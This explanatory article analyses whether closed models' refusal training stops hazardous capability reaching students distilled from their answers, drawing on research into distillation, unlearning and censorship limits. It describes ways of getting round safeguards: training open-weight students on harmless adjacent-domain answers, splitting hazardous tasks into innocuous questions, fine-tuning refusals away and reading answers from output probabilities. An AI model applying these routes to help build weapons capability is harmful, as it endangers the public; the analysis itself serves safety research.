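# Whether refusal training in closed AI models keeps hazardous knowledge out of models trained on their answers

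## How a model is trained on another's answers, and what a refusal withholds

Distillation is training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But the technique also works without the consent of the teacher's developer, because the answers that any paying user receives are enough to train on. US developers have accused several Chinese companies of collecting answers this way on a very large scale.

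Many of the most capable models are closed, which means that the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private and people can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* that a student model can pick up a teacher's capabilities without its safety measures. How far this holds for hazardous capability, meaning the ability to give real help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, is much less clear, because the teacher is supposed to refuse requests for that help.

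In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher. This closed model declines requests about chemical weapons but readily answers questions about making harmless compounds. The researchers collected about 5,000 of these answers, each innocuous on its own, and used them to train several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. These students then did better on a set of chemical weapons tasks than they had before, though not as well as the teacher could have done without its safeguards. Such material is called adjacent-domain data, meaning harmless questions and answers from a field close to the hazardous one.

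### What a student can receive

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The richest thing a teacher can hand over is that whole list of probabilities. After the words "The capital of Australia is", the written text shows only "Canberra", whereas the list also shows how close "Sydney" came. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives a general objective for training on such lists:

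$$L = \alpha T^2 \, D_{KL}(p_T \,\|\, q_T) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\log q_1(y)$$

p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, and the subscript gives the temperature. The first term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. A temperature T above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so that unlikely tokens count for more. The second term is the ordinary error on the correct text y, at a temperature of 1, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers call this white-box distillation because it needs access to the teacher's internals.

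Most users of a closed model have no such view. They get text, and training on text alone is black-box distillation. The dominant method, as *SODA* (2026) describes it, is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to imitate the teacher's written answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^t)}\big[\log q_\theta(y^t \mid x)\big]$$

Here x is a question, yᵗ is the teacher's answer to it, and q is the probability that the student, with weights θ, assigns to that answer. Training raises q only for the answers in the collection. The objective contains no term for questions that nobody asked or that the teacher declined to answer.

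The text may include more than the answer, because many current models write out intermediate steps first. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines a reasoning trace as a sequence (s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, a), where each s is a step and a is the final answer. A student trained on traces gets the teacher's steps and checks as well as its answers, which is why the Frontier Model Forum calls traces a prime target for unauthorised distillation.

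A teacher can also mark the student's own attempts. The student tries a problem, the teacher judges the result, and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding attempts that succeed) makes the better attempts more likely. A capable marker matters more for some tasks than others. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that checking a simple sum takes little ability, while judging whether someone has converted a whole codebase into another programming language with every feature intact takes a great deal. The student produces all the content in this method, and the teacher only judges it. A teacher that refuses to write a hazardous procedure will presumably refuse to mark one too, but it will still mark harmless work in the same science.

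### What closed services expose

Every service provides final text, since that is the product, and a grade is also text. Output probabilities are harder to get. In documentation from July 2025, Microsoft lists them among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support on its Azure cloud. Google, by contrast, expanded access that month. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that developers could see the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives, which are a small part of the full list. Google may be reducing even this access. By August 2026, J_Kvt had reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, that two newer Gemini models returned no probabilities while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. One user's complaint is weak evidence about a company's policy, but it suggests that nobody should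 count on having access to these probabilities.

The large developers now hide reasoning traces as well. OpenAI offers an optional summary of the reasoning but withholds the raw text, according to its programming guide *Reasoning models*, and Google likewise returns only summaries for Gemini. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a choice between a summary and an empty field, which is the default on recent models, and adds that several of these models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer when asked. The practice is fairly new, since Anthropic's *extended thinking* records that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning and that customers had to ask the sales team for it only from Claude 4 onward. Unlike OpenAI's hosted models, its open-weight model exposes its raw reasoning, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass it on.

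A summary still has some value to a student, since Anthropic says it preserves the key ideas. So a realistic student of a closed model learns from permitted answers, grades on permitted work, and perhaps some summarised reasoning. Hiding the traces withholds part of the teacher's work on every question, while refusing requests withholds all of it on a small set of questions.

### What refusal training and classifiers act on

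In refusal training, developers show a model examples of refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it reliably declines harmful requests. An output classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones, regardless of what the main model would have written. A safeguarded model has one or both of these protections.

Both check whether a single request or answer could do harm, so they allow a question about making an ordinary compound, which is harmless on its own. They do not check the combined effect of five thousand such answers. Developers also monitor accounts for signs of bulk collection, a separate defence that would be needed even if refusals were perfect.

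These protections also don't remove anything from the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by what they act on. A developer can remove dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data or by making the model unlearn it afterwards. Training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting who gets access all leave that knowledge in place.

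Their measurements support this, at least for open-weight models. They tested two families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, before and after removing the safeguards. They measured knowledge using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, nearly 4,000 benign multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous expertise, and used a separate set of openly dangerous requests to measure compliance. In biology, the original Llama-3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy on the knowledge questions, which instead depended on model size, rising from around 55% for the smallest Llama-3 model to about 85% for the largest. Blind guessing would score 25%.

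The researchers read the model's answer from the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D, not from what it wrote, so they could recover a choice even when the most likely written response was a refusal. The probabilities can therefore still contain the answer when the model refuses in words. This gives developers of closed models a good reason to keep the full list of probabilities private, and it means that results from white-box distillation should be applied to closed teachers with care.

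Outsiders cannot repeat this measurement on a closed model's weights. The inference still looks safe to me for classifiers, since a separate model that blocks an answer cannot erase anything from the model that wrote it. There is some direct evidence that refusal training also leaves the knowledge in place. Kaunismaa and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its refusals circumvented as their upper benchmark on the weapons tasks, and it far outperformed the untrained open-weight models.

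### Willingness and capability

The same results distinguish a model's willingness to answer a dangerous request from its capability, meaning how good the answer would be. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two to get a rough score for what they call effective dangerous capability. A model that knows 85% of the answers and complies with 5% of the requests scores about 0.04. If compliance rises to 95%, the same model scores about 0.81, even though it has learned nothing new. Dombrowski and colleagues call the score a proxy, since a model may do worse on truly dangerous questions than on the benign ones used in their place.

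When a student model's weights are open, its willingness to answer is easier to change than its capability. Anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, and a student that learned only from a teacher's helpful answers may have few refusals to begin with. In the Llama-3 tests, removing safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered answer quality on harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although another technique lowered it hardly at all. The safeguards in those tests were fairly simple, and the effect may differ for a newer model such as GLM-5.3. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a student's refusals for protection. The teacher's refusals matter here because they might keep the student from becoming capable in the first place.

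### What a student may lack

Capability has several parts, and a refusal may protect some much better than others. A student model may lack specific facts, such as the temperature at which a particular reaction runs. It may lack procedural skill in the field, such as knowing how to order the steps of a laboratory procedure, choose compatible materials, and recognise when a step has gone wrong. Or it may be short of general reasoning, the ability to keep a long plan coherent and check it for contradictions, which is useful in chemistry but not specific to it.

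The boundaries between these parts are blurry, since any procedure is full of facts, but a response can get one part right and another wrong. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that a response could contain most of the technical terms in a marking scheme and still put the steps in a physically implausible order. A well-organised procedure can also fail because of one wrong solvent. Because multiple-choice tests mostly measure facts, a student model could improve a great deal at laboratory planning without scoring higher on them.

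Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, usually covers a large part of the public internet, so a student may already hold facts that it uses badly. Training on harmless answers could then raise its performance on hazardous tasks by elicitation, which means bringing out knowledge or skill that a model already has but does not show by default. Elicitation and new learning can look the same from the outside. But if the gain is mostly elicitation, the student's own pre-training limits how far it can improve, and a better teacher helps only until it has brought out what the student already has.

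### Two expectations

One might expect that a student model cannot learn what its teacher never said. Training rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's answers, and if nothing else implies a withheld fact, the student cannot infer it from any number of harmless answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists as a drawback of distilling through a paid service that it "cannot introduce genuinely new knowledge". That remark is about the limit set by the teacher's ability, but it can reasonably be extended to refusals, because a fact the teacher always withholds is as unavailable to the student as one the teacher doesn't know. On this view, refusal training also helps keep hazardous knowledge out of models trained on the teacher's answers.

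The opposite expectation is that skill carries over to hazardous tasks. Much of the work in a hazardous project is routine for legitimate chemists, biologists and programmers, and the teacher explains it freely. Kaunismaa and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on one set of tasks improved performance on others. The Frontier Model Forum expects scientific reasoning to transfer through distillation and says this may affect fields relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. I would treat the Forum's view as an informed guess, because it offers no measurements and its members have a commercial interest in discouraging distillation.

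The first expectation is most convincing about facts and the second about skill, so they conflict less than they seem to. The real disagreement is over whether a lack of facts or a lack of skill holds the student back. Refusals could protect a lot if a would-be attacker's model mainly lacks a few well-guarded details, but they protect rather little if it has the details, or can look them up, and mainly lacks the competence to use them.

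The cleanest test would be to train the same student twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without, and compare the results. CNAS notes that nobody outside the companies can do this for a leading commercial model, because outsiders don't have the starting model, its private training data or the collected answers, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Controlled experiments therefore use smaller students and narrower tasks, which leaves some doubt about how well they represent a large developer's efforts.

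Hazardous capability might reach a student despite the teacher's refusals by three routes. The first is general skill. Ordinary answers can make the student better at reasoning or chemistry, and the improvement extends to tasks the teacher would have refused. The second is decomposition, in which someone splits a hazardous problem into questions that each look harmless. Kaunismaa and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did this while using several models side by side, but the answers could equally be used as training data. A safeguard that judges one exchange at a time would have difficulty detecting this. The third is recombination with open data, where the student learns skills from the teacher and gets the missing facts from textbooks, papers or its own pre-training. Making the teacher refuse more reliably would not block this third route, because the teacher never has to supply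 the dangerous part.

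## What permitted answers can reveal about withheld ones, in theory

The expectation that a student model cannot learn what its teacher never said has an exact counterpart in information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another. This counterpart is the best argument that refusal training works, and it rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality.

### The information limit

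Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the average amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero when A and B are independent, and it equals the whole of the original uncertainty when B settles A completely. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the inequality for a source W, data X collected from it, and anything Y that someone computes from the data:

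$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

No processing of X, deterministic or random, can make Y more informative about W than X already was.

Distillation fits this pattern. Let F be a fact that the teacher withholds, D the collected answers, and B everything else that shapes the student, including its pre-training text. Training computes the student's weights S from D and B, along with some random choices that have nothing to do with F. So

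$$I(F;S) \;\le\; I(F;D,B) \;=\; I(F;B) + I(F;D \mid B)$$

I(F; B) measures what the student's other data reveal about F, and I(F; D | B) measures what the teacher's answers add once those data are known. Refusal training can reduce only the second term. If the answers add nothing about F, no amount or method of training on them can give the student more information about F than its other data provide.

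Fano's inequality, a related theorem, turns this into a limit on how likely the student is to guess F correctly. Suppose F is one of about a million equally likely values, so that identifying it takes 20 bits (one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely). A student with I bits of information about F can name it correctly with a probability of at most (I + 1)/20, so five bits would allow at most a 30% chance.

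The argument suits a randomly chosen password because nothing else in the world depends on it. A scientific fact, such as the temperature at which a reaction runs, follows from physical laws that also govern thousands of reactions the teacher will discuss. One can still treat the temperature as uncertain to someone who doesn't know it, but one cannot assume that the harmless answers are independent of it. The inequality always holds, but how much it protects depends on how much information the permitted answers add, which the theorem does not specify.

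### Inference, public facts and computation

Researchers who try to make models unlearn facts have met the same problem. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the unlearning of a fact deep only if a given set of inference rules cannot derive it from the facts the model retains. If the fact itself is gone but the remaining facts still imply it, the unlearning is superficial. Similarly, refusals protect a fact only if nobody can deduce it from the answers the teacher still gives, combined with information available elsewhere.

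*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives some harmless examples. In one, unlearning made a model much less certain that the company Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto, raising the entropy of that fact, a measure of the model's uncertainty, from 0.411 to 1.205. But the model was still more confident that Oxford Properties owns another firm, Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.726), and that this firm owns Brookfield Place (0.361). Together, these two facts imply the erased one. In another example, the model could no longer identify which New Jersey county contains Bridgewater Township but could still identify the county of a neighbouring town. That makes the right answer likely but not certain, since a county line can run between neighbours. Answers about harmless chemistry would probably narrow the possibilities for a withheld answer more often than they settled it.

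*UnUnlearning* (2024) calls given facts "axioms" and the facts derived from them "theorems". A developer can withhold an axiom, but anyone who has the axioms behind a theorem can derive it again. The paper adds that a refusal can be informative, because refusing to give a particular recipe helps a malicious user see which recipes matter. The collected data D therefore include the pattern of refusals as well as the answers.

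A teacher's output probabilities may carry traces of a withheld answer even when the visible text is unrelated to it. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that a small open model's output on one prompt is close to a weighted combination of its outputs on unrelated prompts, even nonsensical ones. This is still some way from a threat to closed teachers, because it requires output probabilities, which closed services mostly hide, and the experiments used the target prompt when fitting the combination. Golowich and colleagues expect that a different model could do the fitting but left this for later work. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that withholding answers on a subject removes every trace of it from a teacher's outputs. A student can also learn to recognise a handwritten digit that was missing from its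 training images.

A simpler gap arises when the fact is public. If a textbook in the student's pre-training data contains the fact, I(F; B) is already large, and the teacher's refusal does not change the limit.

Finzi and colleagues point out that the data-processing inequality also assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which no student has. A student may therefore be unable, in practice, to extract information that is present in the teacher's answers. In one of their experiments, a model had to predict the result of applying a scrambling rule to 32 binary digits, some of which the researchers had hidden. The computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden digits, as if the model were trying every possible combination. Where the hidden information was easier to infer, a model did learn to estimate it from the rest of the data, although the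 process that generated the data did no such estimation.

A student with limited computation can also gain more from the teacher's answers than the inequality suggests. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing only against itself. In the strict sense, the rules of chess already contain all the information about good play, but reading them doesn't make anyone a strong player. A student with chemistry textbooks in its pre-training data may be in a similar position. The teacher's worked answers would then give it the results of reasoning it could not have done itself, even if they add no information in the strict sense. So the inequality can firmly limit the facts a student gains from the answers, but it doesn't usefully limit the skill it gains.

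### Harmless parts of a forbidden whole

A developer might hope to reduce what the permitted answers add by judging each one more carefully. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no amount of care over single outputs can guarantee safety. They define censorship as a function f that leaves a string x alone if it belongs to a set P of permissible strings, and otherwise replaces it with a permissible string x′, such as a refusal:

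$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \in P \\ x' & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They call censorship semantic if P depends on what strings mean, and syntactic if P depends only on their form, as with a list of banned words. Two of their results concern semantic censorship.

One argument applies Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. So if whether code is permissible depends on what the code does, no filter can judge all code correctly. The theorem assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real ones.

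The other result covers outputs of limited length and rests on three assumptions. The model must be able to apply any reversible re-encoding that a user specifies. The user may have a decoding method that the filter lacks. And a forbidden text must remain forbidden in encoded form if the recipient can decode it. Under these assumptions, P must contain either every string or none. If some strings were allowed and others forbidden, a user could pair some allowed strings with an equal number of forbidden ones and have each allowed string encode its forbidden partner. The filter would then have to forbid those allowed strings too, which is a contradiction.

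The theorem rules out certainty, but a filter could still catch almost everything in practice, and real models do not follow every instruction reliably. The theorem also concerns users who get a model to disguise a forbidden answer. Someone collecting harmless answers as training data does not need to do that, so the theorem matters less for distillation than it might appear.

Their argument about composition matters more. A complex text w consists of parts e₁ to eₙ and a structure S that puts them together:

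$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n)$$

Every part can be permissible even when w is not. If a user obtains the parts in separate conversations, a filter that examines one of them has no access to the others or to S. Even a filter that judged single outputs perfectly would not prevent this, because each output it let through would be permissible. A service could avoid the problem by offering only a fixed list of approved questions and answers and checking every combination in advance. But it would then be little more than a lookup table, and Glukhov and colleagues note that there could be too many combinations to check in practice.

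They also state that the argument assumes the user knows S and knows which parts to ask for. Every forbidden text is made up of permitted letters, but a person who could put them in the right order would already know the text. Harmless parts therefore help little when the structure is hard to obtain. In distillation, much depends on where the student gets the structure. The published literature may supply it, and the student may also be able to work it out through general planning skill, which the teacher's ordinary answers might improve.

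### Measuring what an adversary can infer

The 2023 paper treats each output as either permissible or not, so it cannot describe an answer that helps slightly. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much an answer helps. It contrasts a security adversary, who tries to force a forbidden output from the model and either succeeds or fails, with an inferential adversary, who wants the answer to a forbidden question q whether or not the model ever states it. The inferential adversary's success depends on how far their beliefs move.

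Let p(a\*|q) be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer a\* at the start, and p(a\*|h, q) the probability after collecting a set h of questions and answers. The impermissible information leakage is

$$\text{IIL} = p(a^*|h,q)\,\log\frac{p(a^*|h,q)}{p(a^*|q)}$$

The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. Multiplying it by the final belief gives about 0.02 for the first and 1.98 for the second (with natural logarithms). If several answers would be dangerous to know, the measure adds up their leakage. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it does not count any growth in the adversary's confidence in harmless answers.

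A defence then has to limit the leakage. Glukhov and colleagues define a (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism as one that keeps expected leakage at or below ε over k exchanges, even if the adversary asks the worst possible questions and holds the worst starting beliefs in some collection Φ. Φ is a weak point in practice because it has to describe what adversaries already know from the literature and from other models, which a developer can only guess.

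Checking every possible set of k questions is impractical, so they prove a bound that starts from a guarantee about single exchanges. Suppose the mechanism limits each exchange to ε and has no knowledge of the others. Then the expected leakage over k exchanges is at most

$$k\epsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} I_{A_q}\big((q_j,a_j);\,H^{j-1}\,\big|\,p_{adv}(\cdot|q)\big)$$

Here A_q is the set of dangerous answers, (q_j, a_j) is the jth exchange, and H^{j−1} is all the exchanges before it. The term kε means that small leaks can add up. The sum accounts for exchanges that reveal more together than separately. For example, if one answer contains a random number and another contains that number plus a secret, neither reveals the secret alone, but subtracting the first from the second does. The sum is zero if, given the truth about q, the answers are deterministic or independent of one another.

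A hypothetical example shows how quickly the guarantee weakens over many exchanges. Suppose a withheld fact has 100 equally plausible values. Going from a 1% belief in the right value to certainty is a leakage of about 4.6. Even with a limit of 0.001 per exchange, the bound over 5,000 exchanges is at least 5. That is more than full disclosure requires, so the mechanism no longer guarantees anything. The 5,000 answers might still not reveal the fact, because they might all repeat the same faint clue or contain no clue at all.

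Tightening the limit has a price. Glukhov and colleagues construct a mechanism that returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank:

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{L_{\max}},\,1\right)$$

L_max is the largest expected leakage that a single unprotected exchange could cause. If a blank reveals nothing, this mechanism meets the limit ε, but its expected usefulness to an honest user falls to a fraction t of what it was. With L_max at 0.5 and ε at 0.001 (again invented), the service would answer one question in 500. The assumption that blanks reveal nothing is reasonable here because they are random. Real refusals are selective, so they can give the kind of hint that *UnUnlearning* describes.

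A more general theorem covers every mechanism that meets the limit and bounds how much an honest user can learn. The bound is the sum of three quantities: ε; the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain even if the answer to the dangerous question were known; and any increase the exchange causes in an adversary's confidence in a harmless conclusion. The limit therefore affects some users more than others. A historian of music would lose almost nothing, since no fact about weapons settles a question about Haydn, but a chemist whose question is closely tied to a dangerous one could lose a great deal. Companies that answer ordinary chemistry questions freely have in effect accepted some leakage in exchange for usefulness, which seems sensible because there are many chemists and few of them are dangerous.

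The paper also proves a data-processing inequality for its measure, which means that further processing of the collected answers cannot increase their leakage. Training is a form of processing, so a limit on what k answers leak also limits what an ideally rational student model could infer from them about the forbidden question. Real students are not ideally rational, so elicitation may improve them by more than the measured leakage implies.

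### Asking the teacher each time, or training once

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* mainly concerns decomposition at the time of use, where an adversary consults the protected model while working on a task. Tests have confirmed that this can work. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe alone. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that decomposition is effective against strongly safeguarded models and that tracking each user's questions over time is a promising defence.

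Kaunismaa and colleagues stress that an adversary who trains an open-weight student on a closed model's answers needs the closed model only while collecting data, and can afterwards use the student alone. A developer who discovers decomposition at the time of use can cut off the adversary's help by closing the account or improving the safeguards, but neither step affects a student already trained.

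Someone splitting up a particular hazardous task has to ask about that task, so the full series of questions may reveal the purpose. But questions for a training set can cover a whole science, and even an observer who reads all of them may find no hazardous goal. They stand out only in number, so anyone monitoring users would have to look for bulk collection. Bulk collection is harder to distinguish from legitimate heavy use than a series of questions that converges on a weapon would be.

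In other respects the student is worse off than someone with access to the teacher, who can ask a follow-up question when a step fails. The student has only what it absorbed in training, and it may not retain a detail that appeared once among thousands of answers. This suggests that decomposition at the time of use is better for obtaining specific facts, while training is better for building general skill. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training on harmless chemistry answers closed roughly 40% of the gap between the student and an unrestricted teacher, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

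### A ten-step task

An invented example shows how much the difference between facts and skill can matter. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, all of which have to go right, and a student does each step correctly with a probability of 0.6. The student completes the task about 0.6% of the time, because 0.6 to the tenth power is about 0.006.

Now suppose the teacher helps with eight of the steps, because they are ordinary laboratory work, but refuses to discuss the other two. Training on the teacher's answers raises the eight steps to 0.85.

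| The student's ability at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| All ten steps at 0.6 | 0.6% |
| Eight steps at 0.85, two at 0.6 | 9.8% |
| All ten steps at 0.85 | 19.7% |
| Nine steps at 0.85, one a guess among 20 values | 1.2% |
| Nine steps at 0.85, one a fact the student cannot find, infer or guess | 0% |

The permitted answers make the student about 16 times as likely to succeed, and the refusals prevent a further doubling. That doubling matters, but it is a small part of the total improvement, and the student might get some of it anyway if the skill it learned on the eight steps carries over to the other two.

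In the last row, one step depends on a fact the student cannot get, so its chance of success is zero however good it becomes at everything else. Refusal then works as its supporters hope, but only if the fact meets several conditions. Every method of doing the task must require it. It must be absent from the student's pre-training data and from anything else the student or its user can consult. It must not follow from the permitted answers, at least not without more work than the user can manage. And the user must be unable to find it by trial and error. This protection weakens easily. In the row with 20 possible values, a blind guess already gives the trained student twice its original chance of success, and a user who can make 20 attempts will do much better.

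The steps are probably not independent. A student that is good at one step is likely to be good at the next, and some tasks are easier throughout. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success at each step, and half are hard, with a 0.3 chance. The average chance per step is still 0.6, but the student now completes about 17% of tasks instead of 0.6%, nearly all of them easy ones. When successes cluster like this, multiplying average probabilities understates how often the student completes every step.

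Errors can cluster because one leads to another. In an experiment reported in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers planted mistakes in a model's record of its earlier work. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn, and using a larger model did not solve the problem. But Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed equally accurate whatever the error rate. For a student without this kind of reasoning, an early mistake may therefore do more damage than the simple calculation implies.

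The calculation also ignores models' ability to correct their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of earlier and later errors by AI agents, and the agents recovered unaided from 56.8% of the later ones. If the student in the example repaired its failed steps at that rate, it would complete the task about 15% of the time with a 0.6 chance of getting each step right at first, and about 51% of the time with a 0.85 chance. These figures are almost certainly too high for laboratory work. A software agent often sees an error message and can try again, but a chemist may not notice a mistake until the material is ruined.

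So the percentages in the table could be too high or too low by a large factor. The zero is more robust, because the chance of getting every step right cannot exceed the chance of getting the hardest one right, no matter how the steps depend on one another. So a single step that the student can never get right makes the whole task impossible. Self-correction helps only if it supplies the missing fact, for instance through an experiment, and in that case the fact was already within the student's reach.

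## Experiments with teachers that stay silent on a subject

No theorem establishes how much a teacher's permitted answers reveal about a subject it avoids, but researchers can test this by deliberately withholding something from a student and checking whether the student picks it up anyway. Most of these experiments use harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, such as a digit, a language or a favourite animal.

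### A digit the student never saw

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a large network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned alone, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities.

They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The new student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised about 87% of the threes. Most of the errors came from the bias, a number that the student adds to its score for the answer "3". Training had pushed this number too low, because 3 was never the right answer. When the researchers raised it, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. They chose the size of the correction by its effect on the test set, which contained threes, so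 the final figure depends partly on information that was not in the student's training.

The student could do this because it saw the teacher's probability for "3" on every other image. The teacher might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. A high temperature enlarges these tiny differences enough for the student to learn from them, over thousands of images, what a 3 looks like. Closed services seldom reveal such probabilities, so the result is weak evidence about a student that receives only text.

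The resemblance between digits does not explain the whole effect. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had teachers memorise random data, in which no pattern connects one item to another. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for some items could still recover part of what the teacher had memorised about the others, and in some cases all of it. With enough probabilities, a student can reproduce everything its teacher does. Even an arbitrary fact such as a password can therefore leak this way, because the teacher stores it in the same weights that produce its other outputs.

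### Students that start from random weights

The best experimental evidence for the protective view comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a small language model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. They trained another, with 300 million parameters, on arithmetic, then suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

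One of their methods trained the model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject. In arithmetic, this cut accuracy on multiplication and division from about 87% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell only from about 87% to 80%. The suppressed model then taught a student that had the same architecture but started from random weights.

This teacher resembles a model with refusal training, because the capability is still in its weights, though its outputs don't show it, and a little further training brings it back. Lee and colleagues used a relearning test to find out whether the student also had the capability in hidden form. They trained the student on the missing subject for 500 steps, at ten different learning rates, and recorded the best score any run had reached at each point. A model that still has a capability recovers it faster under this test than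 a model that never had it can learn it. For comparison, they trained another model from scratch on data without the missing subject.

The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the comparison model. The protection was weaker where suppression had worked badly in the teacher. In arithmetic, one method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, and that teacher's student relearned faster than the other students.

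These students were trained on the teacher's full probabilities, including those for Korean text or multiplication problems, and still did not regain the capability. The result probably differs from the missing-digit experiment because the two teachers' outputs contained different information. Hinton's teacher had learned about threes and nothing suppressed that knowledge, so its probabilities still reflected it. Lee and colleagues had trained their teachers until the outputs on the unwanted subject were nearly useless. A refusing chatbot falls between the two, since it withholds dangerous answers but still gives its best answers in neighbouring fields.

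Starting again from random weights is expensive, because the student has to relearn everything else as well. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the suppressed model only partly before distilling its old behaviour back into it:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here θ is the model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much compute. Smaller values of α reduced the compute needed but gave less protection.

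Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model, using the biology and cybersecurity questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. With α at 0.25, the model resisted relearning better than after suppression alone. But its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and rival methods reached a similar balance between safety and usefulness. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little data, equal to only 0.015% of the model's pretraining corpus. The evidence is therefore much stronger for Korean and multiplication than for hazardous knowledge.

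### Students that already know something

A student that starts with random weights can learn only from its teacher. But anyone copying a closed model will usually start from a capable open-weight model, because even a few million answers are far too few to teach a model language from scratch. The open-weight model has already been trained on a great deal of public chemistry and biology, unless its developer filtered hazardous text out of the pretraining data.

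Lee and colleagues ran an experiment closer to this case. They took a model that already had both the wanted and unwanted capabilities and trained it to imitate a teacher that had never been trained on the unwanted subject. Its outputs came to match the teacher's almost exactly, including on that subject. Yet in the relearning test it recovered the missing capability far faster than either the teacher or a student that had started from random weights, so the training had hidden its knowledge without removing it.

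A teacher's refusals are therefore unlikely to remove anything a pretrained student already knows. Lee and colleagues had to train their student on the unwanted subject to suppress it, but the answers collected from a closed model normally leave the hazardous subject out. Someone distilling a closed model thus has even less reason to expect the student to lose knowledge than this experiment suggests.

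### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Data can also transmit a trait that appears nowhere in it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any response that contains something other than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the rest. In some cases, the student then names "cat" as its favourite animal much more often than it did before.

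Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation. If teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions, learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction. They also found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that transfer might require the same starting weights.

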